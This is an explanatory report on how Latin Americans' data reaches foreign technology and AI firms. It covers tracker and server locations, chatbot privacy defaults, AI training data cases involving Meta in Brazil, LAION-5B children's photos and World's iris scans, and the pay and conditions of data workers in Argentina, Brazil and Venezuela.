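Companies have a strong reason to serve Latin American visitors from nearby, so these figures don't necessarily mean that most of the region's web traffic runs to the United States. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, and São Paulo is roughly 7,500 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia, so a request and its reply need at least 75 milliseconds. A secure connection takes two or three such exchanges before any content arrives, and a page may need several connections. Companies that sell faster page loading therefore keep copies of popular pages in many cities. They often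 give machines in different places the same internet address, a technique called anycast, and the network sends each visitor to one nearby.

When Habib and colleagues looked up server locations, they found that many sites with North American providers were delivered from the continent where their readers lived. Their method also identifies only the last company in the chain, the one that delivers the site to the reader. If the shop chain in Recife puts Cloudflare in front of its online store, customers' requests may go no further than a Cloudflare machine in Brazil, while the sales records stay on the rented servers in the United States. The study would list the store under Cloudflare whether or not requests reached those servers.

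Tracker locations vary just as much. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) loaded 743 popular sites from eight places and looked up where the tracking requests went.

| Visitor's location | Tracking requests that stayed in the visitor's own legal area |
|---|---|
| United States (Ohio and California) | 69–72% |
| France, Germany and Ireland (the European Economic Area counts as one) | 41–56% |
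| Singapore | 31% |
| India | 26% |
| Canada | 6.5% |

Canada's low figure probably reflects how close it is to the world's largest group of data centres, since a server in New York can serve Toronto quickly. Prasad and colleagues did not include a location in Latin America. Mexico might look like Canada for the same reason, and Brazil, which is far from those data centres and has a large market, might look more like India, but this is a guess. The percentages also lean low because the researchers counted a request as leaving if any one of several lookups pointed abroad. They also removed anycast addresses where they could, which would tend to exclude services with machines close to the user.

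Data sent to a tracker does not necessarily go to the country where the tracker's owner is based. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) traced requests from European Union countries to trackers in places whose privacy protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. Of 19 routes from Greece to Hong Kong, 17 ended at trackers belonging to Facebook, an American company. Google accounted for most of the tracker traffic from EU countries to India.

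For some purposes, where a company is based still matters more than where its servers are. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) reports that most trackers were US-based even for users in China, which has its own large tracking industry. It also cites the argument that this concentration puts the US National Security Agency in a particularly good position to track foreigners online. Moving a US company's server to São Paulo would make that harder for an agency that taps cables in the United States, but would do less to hinder one that can order the company to hand over its files.

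### Chatbots as a newer route

A tracker infers what Lucía wants from the pages she opens, but she tells a chatbot company in her own words. When she asks about fractions, she may include the class's test results and mention that one pupil's parents are separating. The pupil and the parents have never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. Software that blocks trackers doesn't help, because Lucía sends all this directly to the company whose app she is using.

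According to Soto and colleagues, Latin America and the Caribbean ranked third among world regions for downloads of generative AI apps in 2025, with Chile, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Panama and the Dominican Republic leading in use. The region accounted for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites but only 11% of its internet users, so the average user there made about 27% more visits than the world average.

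Web visits are a rough measure of the data involved, because a visit can last five seconds or an hour. They also leave out questions that people type to an assistant inside WhatsApp or another app, and questions that reach a foreign model through a local company, such as those from the clients of Lucía's bank.

A chatbot company can receive a message on a server in São Paulo, so that the app responds quickly, and then pass it to a model running on chips in the United States. A test that checked only the app's first point of contact would wrongly record that the data stayed in Brazil.

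Whether a chatbot conversation becomes training data depends largely on the provider's terms, and often most of all on the default they set. In a hypothetical country with 10 million users, of whom 5% ever change their settings, a company would get the chats of 9.5 million people if it trained on them unless users objected, but those of only 500,000 if users had to agree first, even though users have the same choice in both cases.

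Default consent rules affect how much websites track their visitors. On a sample of 36 global sites, Yu and colleagues found that ignoring the cookie banner instead of accepting tracking cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany, where ignoring it counts as refusal, but by only 21.1% in California, where it counts as consent. Many people also accept tracking when asked directly. Prasad and colleagues cite research in which 72% of users chose "Accept all", and in their own test from France, accepting raised the average number of tracking domains per site from 9.3 to 33.9.

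Other clauses determine how long the company keeps a conversation, whether its staff or contractors may read it, and whether it may use the contents to choose advertisements. Storage time matters less once a model has been trained on the chat. If Lucía deletes her chat after that, the company can remove the text from its servers, but the chat has already slightly changed the model. To undo this, the company would usually have to train the model again without the chat.

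### What happens after the data reaches a server

All of these measurements cover only what can be observed from the user's side, and they miss much of that. Yu and colleagues ran their tests on Google's cloud, but Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026), in *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, found that websites often recognise cloud machines and treat them differently from people at home. They used physical computers on local networks in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. For any two of these countries, only 38–50% of global sites loaded the same set of trackers, so results from São Paulo should not be assumed to apply in Bogotá or Lima. Automated visits also rarely log in, so they record little of what happens inside an email account or an online bank.

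Some sites send data to advertising companies from their own servers instead of through the browser. When a shop reports a purchase this way, Lucía's phone never contacts the advertising company, so a study like that of Yu and colleagues would not count the transfer. Their figures for Brazil could therefore be too low, but they could also be too high if some trackers discard the data they receive.

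These methods cannot show what happens to data after it reaches the first server. The log of requests looks the same whether the company deletes the record of Lucía's visit after a minute, keeps it for ten years, sells it or trains a model on it. Nor does the log show whether an engineer in California opens a file on a machine in Brazil. Evidence of this has to come from contracts, company records, former employees and official investigations, and it usually covers one company at a time.

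In the best-known example, Facebook let an outside app collect data about its users, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Journalists and a former employee of the firm revealed this, and regulators in several countries investigated. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later settled a case with Australia's privacy regulator for A$50 million. A researcher watching the users' browsers could have seen them connect to Facebook, but not the transfer of their data to the firm.

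## Text, photos and iris scans gathered to build AI systems

Suppose Lucía also keeps a public blog, where she has posted lesson plans and a photo of a class party. A program can visit the blog and copy them without using a tracker. AI developers obtain much of their training data this way.

### From a public page to a trained model

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, notes its links, follows them and repeats the process. Some companies run their own crawlers, but many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that copies billions of public pages and gives the copies away. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay out with a file called robots.txt, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

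Developers then filter the pages with software that strips out menus and advertisements, identifies the language, and deletes spam and other unwanted text. Many filters score a page by how closely it resembles examples of good writing. If those examples are mostly in English, a lesson plan in Colombian Spanish may score badly even if it is well written.

The software then removes duplicates by comparing short runs of words across pages and dropping near copies, so a news agency story that forty newspapers printed ends up in the collection once or a few times. This saves computing time and makes the model less likely to memorise a passage. The remaining text goes into training.

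Pictures are collected in a similar way. The software looks for images with captions and keeps a pair if another model scores the caption as a good match for the picture. A social media company can skip the crawling because its users' posts are already on its servers.

At most of these steps somebody could ask for consent, but rarely from everyone concerned.

| Step | Who could agree or refuse | Main difficulty |
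|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The person who posts | Lucía cannot foresee uses that begin years later, and nobody asks the children in her photo |
| Crawling | The site owner | The owner may be neither the author nor anyone in the picture |
| Filtering | People who find themselves in the collection | Most developers keep their collections private |
| Training on a platform's own posts | Each user, after a notice | The result depends on what happens to people who don't answer |
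| After training | Anyone who asks for deletion | The developer can delete the file, but the model has already learned from it |

Copyright law governs the separate question of whether developers owe authors payment.

### Meta and the posts of Brazilian users

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on information its users had made public. Brazil has 102 million active Facebook users. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection without waiting for a complaint, and on 2 July it ordered Meta to stop immediately. The order covered all of Meta's products, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD determina suspensão cautelar do tratamento de dados pessoais* (2024), a law firm's summary. Rede Onda Digital reported a fine of R$50,000 (about US$9,000) for each day of non-compliance.

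Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains why the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, objected to Meta training AI on users' posts and photos. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent as long as it respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. The ANPD argued that posts and photos can reveal religion, politics or sexuality, which Brazilian law treats as sensitive data that companies can use only with consent or in a short list of situations. Even for other data, it argued, people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on it.

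Meta had told users in the European Union about the change by email and in the app, but Brazilians had to find it in Meta's online privacy centre and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta also had not explained how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the directors kept the order in force because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence. On 30 August they lifted it for adults' data. By then Meta had agreed to notify people by email and in the app at least 30 days before it began training, to simplify the refusal form and open it to people without accounts, and to replace identifying details before using the data. Meta still could not train on data about under-18s.

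Brazilians gained roughly the notice that Europeans already had, but Meta still didn't have to ask for their consent. It can use the posts of anyone who ignores the email. The ANPD also left the main legal question, whether legitimate interests can justify AI training, for the full inspection. The August decision did not make clear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian posts before July, or what would happen to that data if so. It also left unclear how Meta would keep minors' data out, since excluding teenagers' accounts would not remove children from photos on their parents' pages.

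The ANPD's stated objections concerned notice to users, their rights over their data, and the protection of children. They did not cover the location of Meta's servers or Brazil's share of the profits, so the case improved the terms on which Meta takes the data but did not change how the income is distributed.

### Brazilian children in an image collection

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes LAION-5B, a dataset covering 5.85 billion captioned images that developers have used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION built it from Common Crawl's copies of the web, and it contains the captions and links to the images but not the images themselves, according to Kowatek's *AI trained on photos from kids’ entire childhood without their consent*. Developers download the images from the original sites.

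In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the LAION-5B collection linked to 170 identifiable photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In one, a two-year-old touches her newborn sister's fingers, and the accompanying text gives both girls' names and the hospital in Santa Catarina where the baby was born. Families had posted many of the pictures on personal blogs and video-sharing sites, some a decade before LAION-5B existed, and the pictures did not seem to turn up in ordinary searches.

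The organisation had checked less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 5,850 images. It called its count of 170 a probable undercount, which must be right. But scaling that count up to the whole collection would be misleading, because it would put Brazilian children in about 3% of all the images, which is hard to believe. The researcher was presumably looking for photos of them.

LAION confirmed that the photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It denied that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data exactly, and argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking photos off the internet. By September, Human Rights Watch had identified photos of 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children, and its *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that a new release no longer contained them. Removing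 the photos did not undo their use in models already trained on the earlier version.

The exposure of the children's names and locations is well documented, but the evidence for some other harms is weaker. Human Rights Watch also reported that at least 85 girls in six Brazilian states had complained of classmates using AI to make sexual images of them. The classmates used photos from the girls' social media profiles, and AI tools can make such images of girls who appear in no training set. Removing Brazilian children's photos from LAION-5B would have protected their privacy but not prevented this abuse.

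It is unclear whether Brazilian law always requires a guardian's consent to process children's data. The report's author, Hye Jung Han, told Fortune (2024) that it does, but in the Meta case the ANPD accepted that a company may in principle rely on legitimate interests instead if it can show that the processing is in the child's best interest. LAION could hardly have shown this for children it did not know were in its dataset.

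Researchers found these photos only because LAION published its collection. Companies that keep their collections private avoid such scrutiny and criticism, even if those collections contain the same pictures.

### Payment for iris scans

The World project, formerly Worldcoin, differs from both cases because it asked people first and paid them. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it, and the World Foundation and a US company, Tools for Humanity, run it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's iris, and software turns the image into a numerical code. The system compares codes to check that each person registers only once, so that the account, called a World ID, can prove its holder is human.

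The company behind World says it deletes the images by default and never sells them, according to El Marplatense's *La Provincia “puso el ojo” sobre la compañía que escanea el iris*. World therefore shows an AI entrepreneur gathering sensitive data in the region, but it is a weak example of data collection for AI training. Regulators examined it as an identity system.

In São Paulo, more than 400,000 people queued to have their irises scanned in exchange for cryptocurrency worth about R$600 (roughly US$100), according to A Gazeta do Amapá. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection in November 2024. On 23 January 2025 it ordered the company to stop paying people but did not ban the scans. Its directors reasoned that consent must be free and informed, that people who urgently need money might agree only for the payment, and that many participants seemed not to know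 they were joining a global identity system.

The company then tried to keep some form of payment. In March 2025 it proposed moving the reward into a separate mini-app and using fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal ground. The directors refused both changes. In ANPD's *Voto Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (2025), Iagê Miola argued that people would still receive money for their scans, and that a company may not switch legal grounds during an inspection without a genuine change of circumstances.

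In May World offered a referral scheme. People would earn nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and receive a reward for each one who was scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought that this complied with the order. In the ANPD's *Voto Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), the director Arthur Sabbat disagreed because each reward would still depend on capturing someone's biometric data. The board kept the ban on paying for scans on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. World had meanwhile stopped operating in Brazil, although it could still scan people without paying them. That suggests the money was the main attraction, as the ANPD believed.

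Colombia went further. Its data protection authority, the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, ordered World to close in October 2025, when World had nearly two million registered users there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The authority rejected the final appeal on 18 June 2026. Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026) lists its reasons, including payment for consent, unclear purposes and the lack of a data policy that met Colombian law.

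On appeal, the companies argued that the iris codes were no longer personal data, because they had encrypted them, split them and spread the fragments over several computers. The authority answered that the system exists to recognise people who have already registered, and that as long as it can do so, the fragments remain linked to those people, however secure they are. This reasoning could apply to many companies besides World, since many describe data as anonymous after similar treatment. The authority also held that Colombian law applies to a foreign company that processes data in Colombia, even if it has no office there.

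Worldcoin had scanned the irises of more than 2.3 million people in Argentina by late 2024, according to BNamericas' *Human interaction verification company aims to grow ecosystem in Argentina*. The national data authority had been investigating the company since before January 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Argentina*, but the penalty came from consumer officials in Buenos Aires Province. They accused Worldcoin of abusive contract terms and of scanning minors, and threatened a fine of up to 1 billion pesos, according to Jaureguy and Iglesia's *BA province accuses US eye-scanning company Worldcoin of abusing consumer rights*. In July 2024 they fined it 194 million pesos, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Buenos Aires Province imposes sanction on Worldcoin* (2024). That was a little over US$200,000, or less than ten US cents for each person scanned in Argentina by late 2024.

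| Place | Decision | Scans afterwards | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ban on payment, 2025 | Legal if unpaid; inspection continued | Not part of the payment ban |
| Colombia | Closure, final in June 2026 | Forbidden | Company must delete it, with proof from an outside body |
| Buenos Aires Province | Fine and removal of abusive terms, 2024 | Allowed | Not part of the reported penalty |

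These decisions are hard to reconcile with the complaint that Latin Americans get nothing for their data, since regulators objected to World paying for it. Someone who queued for R$600 might reasonably ask why the state lets adults do dangerous jobs for money but not sell an image of their eye. The ANPD's best answer is that the effects of the collection may be irreversible, because an iris can't be replaced like a stolen password, and that people who agree under pressure know little about its purpose. Yet the ANPD let Meta resume training on Brazilians' posts without payment or consent. The law's stricter treatment of biometric data explains part of the difference, but the ANPD had itself warned that posts may contain sensitive data too.

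### The region's small share of training data

Other critics complain that AI developers use too little data from Latin America. Smart (2025), in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, notes that 109 of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 came from the United States and 20 from China. The developers of these models decide how much Spanish or Portuguese goes into the training data.

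In recent years, Spanish has made up between 4% and 5% of Common Crawl's pages and Portuguese about 2%, according to its own statistics. The shares can be much smaller after filtering. In 2023, Meta reported that the training data for its Llama 2 model was 89.7% English, 0.13% Spanish and 0.09% Portuguese. Meta intended Llama 2 mainly for use in English, so the small share of Spanish was largely a choice and is little guide to how much Spanish text was available. In 2024, the company reported that all languages other than English made up a little over 5% of the data for Llama 3. These are older models, and developers rarely publish such breakdowns.

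Language shares also overstate the region's contribution, since they include text from Spain, Portugal and Spanish speakers in the United States. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) recorded where the makers of nearly 4,000 public datasets were based. Organisations in Africa and South America together accounted for less than 0.2% of the content, while those in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text. These figures are based on who assembled the data, so Lucía's blog would count as North American if a US university had collected it.

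Models can do poorly on questions about local life when they are trained on little data about it. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on everyday questions about food, holidays, school and work in 16 countries and regions. Mexico was the only one in Latin America, so the test doesn't measure how well models do on countries such as Bolivia or Honduras. The models did better on cultures with a large presence online, and GPT-4's scores for its best and worst cultures differed by as much as 57 percentage points. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models have far broader knowledge, so the study is better evidence that models do worse on cultures with less presence online than of how large the gap is today.

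### How both complaints can be true

A company can take a lot of data from each person in Latin America even if the region makes up only a small part of its training data. Suppose each of Brazil's 102 million Facebook users has written 1,000 words of public posts, and Meta trains on all of them. Meta would have used everything these people ever posted publicly, some of it intimate, and they could feel exposed. But the posts would total 102 billion words, about 1% of a training set of 10 trillion words, so the model could still be weak on Brazil.

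If regulators make it easier for people to refuse data collection, less Brazilian text will reach AI models, but governments that want models with better knowledge of Brazil need more of it collected. These aims conflict only partly because they involve different material. A model can learn Brazilian history, law and school vocabulary from newspapers, textbooks and public records, without a family's photos. Developers of the regional model Latam-GPT are trying this approach by seeking text through agreements with institutions. Slang and everyday speech are harder to find in such sources, so protecting privacy does limit what models can learn about them.

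Better representation in training data can also cause harm. Human Rights Watch objected to the use of the photos partly because images of Brazilian children help a model produce realistic pictures of them, including abusive ones. A family may want an image generator to depict São Paulo's streets accurately without wanting it to produce realistic images of their children.

### What Indigenous communities ask before others use their languages

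The shortage is much more severe for Indigenous languages. Meta listed every language that made up at least 0.005% of Llama 2's training data. The list included Slovenian, which has about two and a half million speakers, but no Indigenous language of Latin America, although Quechua and Guaraní each have several million. Much of the digital text in such languages consists of Bible translations, which teach a model little about everyday settings such as clinics and markets.

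Many Indigenous advocates want to settle the terms of data collection before developers gather the data. Roberts and Montoya (2023), in *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, cite a definition of Indigenous data sovereignty as the right of Indigenous peoples to own, control, access and possess data about their members, knowledge, customs and territories. Unlike ordinary data protection rights, this right belongs to a people as well as to individuals.

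Suppose university linguists recorded 200 hours of Quechua stories in a village near Cusco in the 1990s, and each speaker signed a form. The university now wants to put the recordings online, where a company could use them to build speech recognition. This would fit the widely used FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. Roberts and Montoya object that these principles take no account of the people the data comes from. They recommend adding the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which an international network of Indigenous data specialists drew up.

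In the village, collective benefit could mean that residents get the speech tool free, or that it works for the local clinic. Authority to control would let the community decide on the new use, because a speaker who agreed to help a linguist in 1995 did not agree to supply a product, and one family cannot release a ceremonial story that belongs to the whole community. Responsibility would oblige the university to explain its plans in Quechua and report back on what the company did. Ethics would require it to weigh possible harms as the community sees them and to leave out some recordings. These steps have to come before training, since a community that withdraws later faces the same problem as the families in LAION-5B.

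It is often unclear who can decide whether a language's data may be used to build AI. Quechua speakers live in several countries, speak varieties that differ widely and have no single body that represents them all. A village council may refuse while a young speaker in Lima wants a chatbot that understands her grandmother. Roberts and Montoya, who work at an institute in San Francisco, say they do not speak for all Indigenous peoples. General principles cannot settle what a particular community wants, so a developer has to ask each one, which takes time and money.

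## Paid work preparing data for foreign AI firms

Lucía earns nothing when a crawler copies her blog, but foreign AI firms also pay people in Latin America to produce data. These workers know they are supplying data and agree to do it for money, so disputes about their work are over how much they earn and who sets the terms.

### One task and the people it pays

*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of data work. Workers prepare data, for example by recording their voices or marking cars in photos. They check the output of finished systems. They also stand in for software that doesn't work. For example, some French shops had cameras that supposedly detected shoplifting automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, were watching the pictures.

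Suppose the chatbot company that Lucía uses wants to know which of two lessons on fractions reads better in Spanish. It hires a contractor, which writes instructions and posts the job on a platform. Andrés, an invented worker in Maracaibo, reads both lessons at home and picks one. Two other people judge the same pair, so the contractor can use the majority's choice. The platform also includes some pairs with known answers and blocks workers who get too many wrong.

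The platform credits Andrés in dollars, but he can withdraw them only once he has earned a minimum amount. He then pays fees to a payment service and to a broker who exchanges the dollars for bolívares. Contractors and platforms rarely publish their margins, so the amounts below are invented.

| Who | What they do | Share of the $0.60 the company pays per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Writes instructions, manages the project, checks quality | $0.20 |
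| Platform | Finds workers, distributes tasks, records answers | $0.15 |
| Payment service and currency broker | Transfer and exchange the money | $0.025 |
| Andrés | Reads the lessons and chooses | $0.225 |

If the platform rejects one answer in ten and pays nothing for it, Andrés averages about 20 cents per answer. The chatbot company keeps all the judgements and can reuse them for later models without paying him.

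Real chains can be longer. Tubaro and colleagues describe a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. A US technology company needed the checks, a Chinese platform supplied them, a Japanese website advertised the job, a Spanish subcontractor recruited the worker and an Italian one managed the daily work. Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo (2023), in *Latin America*, argue that such layers make it harder for workers to unionize and demand better conditions.

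Some data workers work in an outsourcing company's office, while others work alone through platforms. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) examines both. Staff at a company in Buenos Aires collected and labelled images under managers who met the clients. Workers on three platforms in Venezuela handled search data, pictures for self-driving cars and content moderation. Buyers tend to choose outsourcing companies for confidential material and open platforms when they need a lot of simple data quickly.

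### Data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of data work within the region. The researchers posted a questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task on Microworkers, a US-based platform. Spanish speakers answered it from late 2020, and Brazilians answered a Portuguese version in January 2023. The researchers also interviewed 15 people in Argentina, 15 in Brazil and 22 in Venezuela, for 45 minutes on average. Nobody knows how many data workers there are or who they are, so the samples cannot represent all of them.

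| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Salaried job elsewhere | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Use the earnings for necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

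The Argentine respondents mostly wanted dollars. In 2022 the exchange rate on parallel markets averaged 98% above the official one, so a small dollar income was worth far more to people who could exchange it outside the banks. More than half of the respondents saved what they earned. Their earnings averaged $83, about half the legal minimum wage of $174, and a third of them earned almost nothing.

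Brazilian data workers were more often women who had children, part-time jobs or no other paid work. They could fit tasks around housework, which women spent almost 40% more time on than men. Brazil's economy was steadier than Argentina's, so people with good jobs had less reason to take up data work.

Venezuelans depended on the work most. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes María, Rogelio and their two children, who returned to Venezuela after the parents lost their work in Bogotá because of the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and labelled streets and cars on an old school computer, eventually earning 18 cents. Rogelio, a computer science teacher, made just over $2 on his first day. In December 2020 the family earned $20 in one day, but within months the best tasks had gone and pay had fallen. By summer 2021 they were no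 longer reaching Hive's weekly withdrawal minimum of $5.

Tubaro and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that even the smallest tasks compare well with Venezuelan wages. Respondents earned an average of $70 a month, about half the average local wage of $138 that the paper cites, although many worked few hours. Some solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds each, that comes to between 18 and 54 cents an hour, compared with about 80 cents for someone earning $138 a month for a 40-hour week. Captchas would make sense mainly for people with much worse alternatives than the average job, and Tubaro and colleagues name public employees and pensioners as especially badly off.

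For a time, one platform also limited Venezuelans, but not other workers, to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly to diversify its workforce and partly because of complaints about quality. The researchers blame power cuts, slow connections and old computers for the quality problems. Some workers risked losing their accounts and earnings by writing scripts to get around the limit or using software to hide their location.

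### Where the clients are

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compares data work in Venezuela and Brazil with data work in Madagascar and France. It draws on interviews and on 283 questionnaires from Venezuela, 477 from Brazil, 296 from Madagascar and 909 from France. The paper concludes that Latin American workers mainly serve clients in the United States and secondarily in Europe, while Malagasy workers mostly serve France, the former colonial power. The Latin American pattern follows US influence more than Spanish or Portuguese rule. The paper calls it a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century US policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas.

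Their map of these flows combines their own interviews with earlier research. It shows where the work goes but not how much there is, so it can't be used to calculate Latin America's share of the world's data work. Not all of the region's work goes north, because captcha platforms are usually Russian.

Workers' hours support the conclusion that most clients are abroad. *Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2023) reports that 27.9% of the Brazilian microworkers in its study worked between 10 pm and 1 am and 9.4% between 1 am and 5 am, partly because new tasks appear during clients' business hours.

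The French results show that AI firms find cheap labour among poor people in rich countries, not only in poor countries. The French platform accepted only residents of France, who worked mostly for French clients, and more than one in five of its workers lived below the poverty line. But French workers usually had another job and could stop doing platform work, while three quarters of Venezuelan respondents relied on the platforms for their main income.

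### Pride and isolation on Toloka

The survey by Williams and colleagues of 100 workers in 16 countries found more positive results. On the Toloka platform, 73% agreed that the work had helped them become financially independent. Most agreed that their family and friends respected it, and one woman said it excused her from family events. Relatives often became more respectful once the pay matched that of an ordinary job.

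The same people felt cut off from one another. Only 22% used any technology to contact other workers. According to Williams and colleagues, 64% wanted more contact, though their figures of 66% for women and 50% for men would average 58%, since half the sample were women. Some workers wanted no contact. One described the others as people who "only care about trying to make a quick buck".

Sampling explains part of the difference in tone between this survey and the three-country comparison. Williams and colleagues judged most of their respondents to be middle class because they had brick houses, their own computers and some English. These are weak signs of wealth, since people who work online from home usually need a computer and many poor Latin American families live in brick houses. Although 24% of respondents lived in Brazil, the survey was available only in Spanish and English, which probably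 favoured educated Brazilians. But class cannot explain the whole difference, since the Venezuelans on Microworkers were more educated than the Toloka group and still spent most of their earnings on necessities.

Both teams recruited through paid tasks, so they missed people who had given up or whom the platforms had blocked. This probably makes their findings too favourable.

The two studies differed more in their questions and comparisons. Williams and colleagues asked workers whether they agreed with statements about respect, independence and time for themselves, and compared the answers with research on India and the United States, where some workers feel ashamed of such jobs. Tubaro's team asked about income, other jobs and what people did with the money, and compared data work with regular employment. Both sets of findings can be true, since a worker can be proud of a job that pays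 badly.

The two teams found similar results where they measured similar things. Toloka workers earned less than $10 a day on average, and 22% of the Brazilians on Microworkers took part in online worker groups. The findings conflict most clearly on Venezuelans, who made up 36% of the Toloka sample. Tubaro's team found them less isolated than workers anywhere else in the region, because they shared tips with relatives, neighbours and large online groups. The Toloka survey has no separate results for Venezuelans, so we can't tell from it whether the platform or the mix of countries explains the difference.

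### An hourly wage in Brazil

The 477 respondents in a study by Viana Braz and colleagues earned an average of $112.05 a month on platforms and spent 15.5 hours a week on paid tasks. Their report gives an hourly rate of $1.80, which matches a four-week month. With an average month of 4.33 weeks, or about 67 paid hours, the rate was closer to $1.67.

According to the report, $358.84 a month equals 1.41 minimum wages, which puts the minimum wage at about $254.50. Brazil's standard legal working week is 44 hours, or about 191 hours a month, so an employee on the minimum wage earned about $1.33 per hour worked.

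Counting only paid time, data work pays 25% more than the minimum wage. But 67.9% of the women and 55.8% of the men logged in at least once a day to look for tasks, which is unpaid. The Brazilian survey did not measure how long they spent looking. In 2018 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, reported that platform workers worldwide spent about 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour.

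| Unpaid minutes per paid hour | Earnings per hour | Compared with the minimum wage of $1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.67 | 25% more |
| 10 | $1.43 | 7% more |
| 15 | $1.33 | Equal |
| 20 | $1.25 | 6% less |
| 30 | $1.11 | 17% less |

By the ILO's figure, Brazilian data workers earned slightly less than the minimum wage. The real gap was larger because employees also get paid holidays, a holiday bonus and a thirteenth monthly salary. These benefits raise the minimum to about $1.60 per hour worked, which is close to what data workers would earn on the platforms even if they spent no time searching for tasks. But 39% of Brazilian workers have informal jobs, which often come without these benefits. For them, the platforms may pay as well as other work.

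Earnings are also spread unevenly. In Brazil, 28% of respondents said they had not earned enough to spend on anything, so a typical worker probably earned less than the $112 average. Too little work was as serious a problem as low rates. Respondents had expected to earn about $321 in the previous month, nearly three times what they received.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The pictures of streets and supermarket shelves that María's family labelled are now much easier to process automatically. A model can draw the first outlines, and a person corrects the mistakes. Models can also evaluate other models' answers, which removes some of Andrés's work.

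Firms still need people for judgements that software makes badly. A study published in October 2026 looked at 35 Europeans who rated chatbot answers to real queries on Outlier, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026). None of them worked in Latin America, so the study doesn't show what the work pays there. Skilled work has not necessarily brought secure contracts. Hendrix's interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026) includes her summary of Posada's argument that terms typical of gig work are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

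Knowing the local language may help some workers in the region. Viana Braz and colleagues link part of Brazil's demand for data work to chatbots, which need examples in the local language. Firms can find people almost anywhere to outline cars in images, but only people who know Colombian Spanish well can judge whether a lesson sounds natural to children in Bogotá.

Workers can also lose tasks when platforms change owners or customers. In June 2025 Meta paid €12.4 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's founder became Meta's head of AI, according to El País' *Los trabajadores europeos que entrenan las IA* (2026). Before the deal, Scale's platform Outlier had also helped train models for Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google. Data workers have no say in such deals, and independent contractors normally have no right to severance pay if the work ends.

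Latin American data workers still organise mostly informally. Venezuelans run groups on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook where they recommend tasks and explain clients' instructions. One Brazilian worker told Viana Braz and colleagues that her platform's rules forbid WhatsApp groups. These groups help people earn more but have little bargaining power, since a platform can easily replace workers who refuse a task.

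On 12 June 2026 the ILO's members adopted a treaty on decent work for people who earn their living through platforms. It is the first binding international labour standard on such work, according to *Historic victory for platform workers* by the ITF, an international federation of transport unions that campaigned for the treaty. Countries still have to turn the treaty into national law, as B.T.'s *Global aftale skal sikre millioner i digitale job* (2026) notes, and it binds only those that ratify it.

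*América Latina avanza en regular el trabajo en plataformas* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, finds progress on platform work in the region but also gaps in labour rights and in control over algorithms. One of the largest gaps is the protection of data workers, because governments have written platform work laws mainly for drivers and couriers. Mexico's law, in force since June 2025, covers only work that requires physical presence, and Uruguay's covers deliveries and passenger transport, so neither protects remote data workers.

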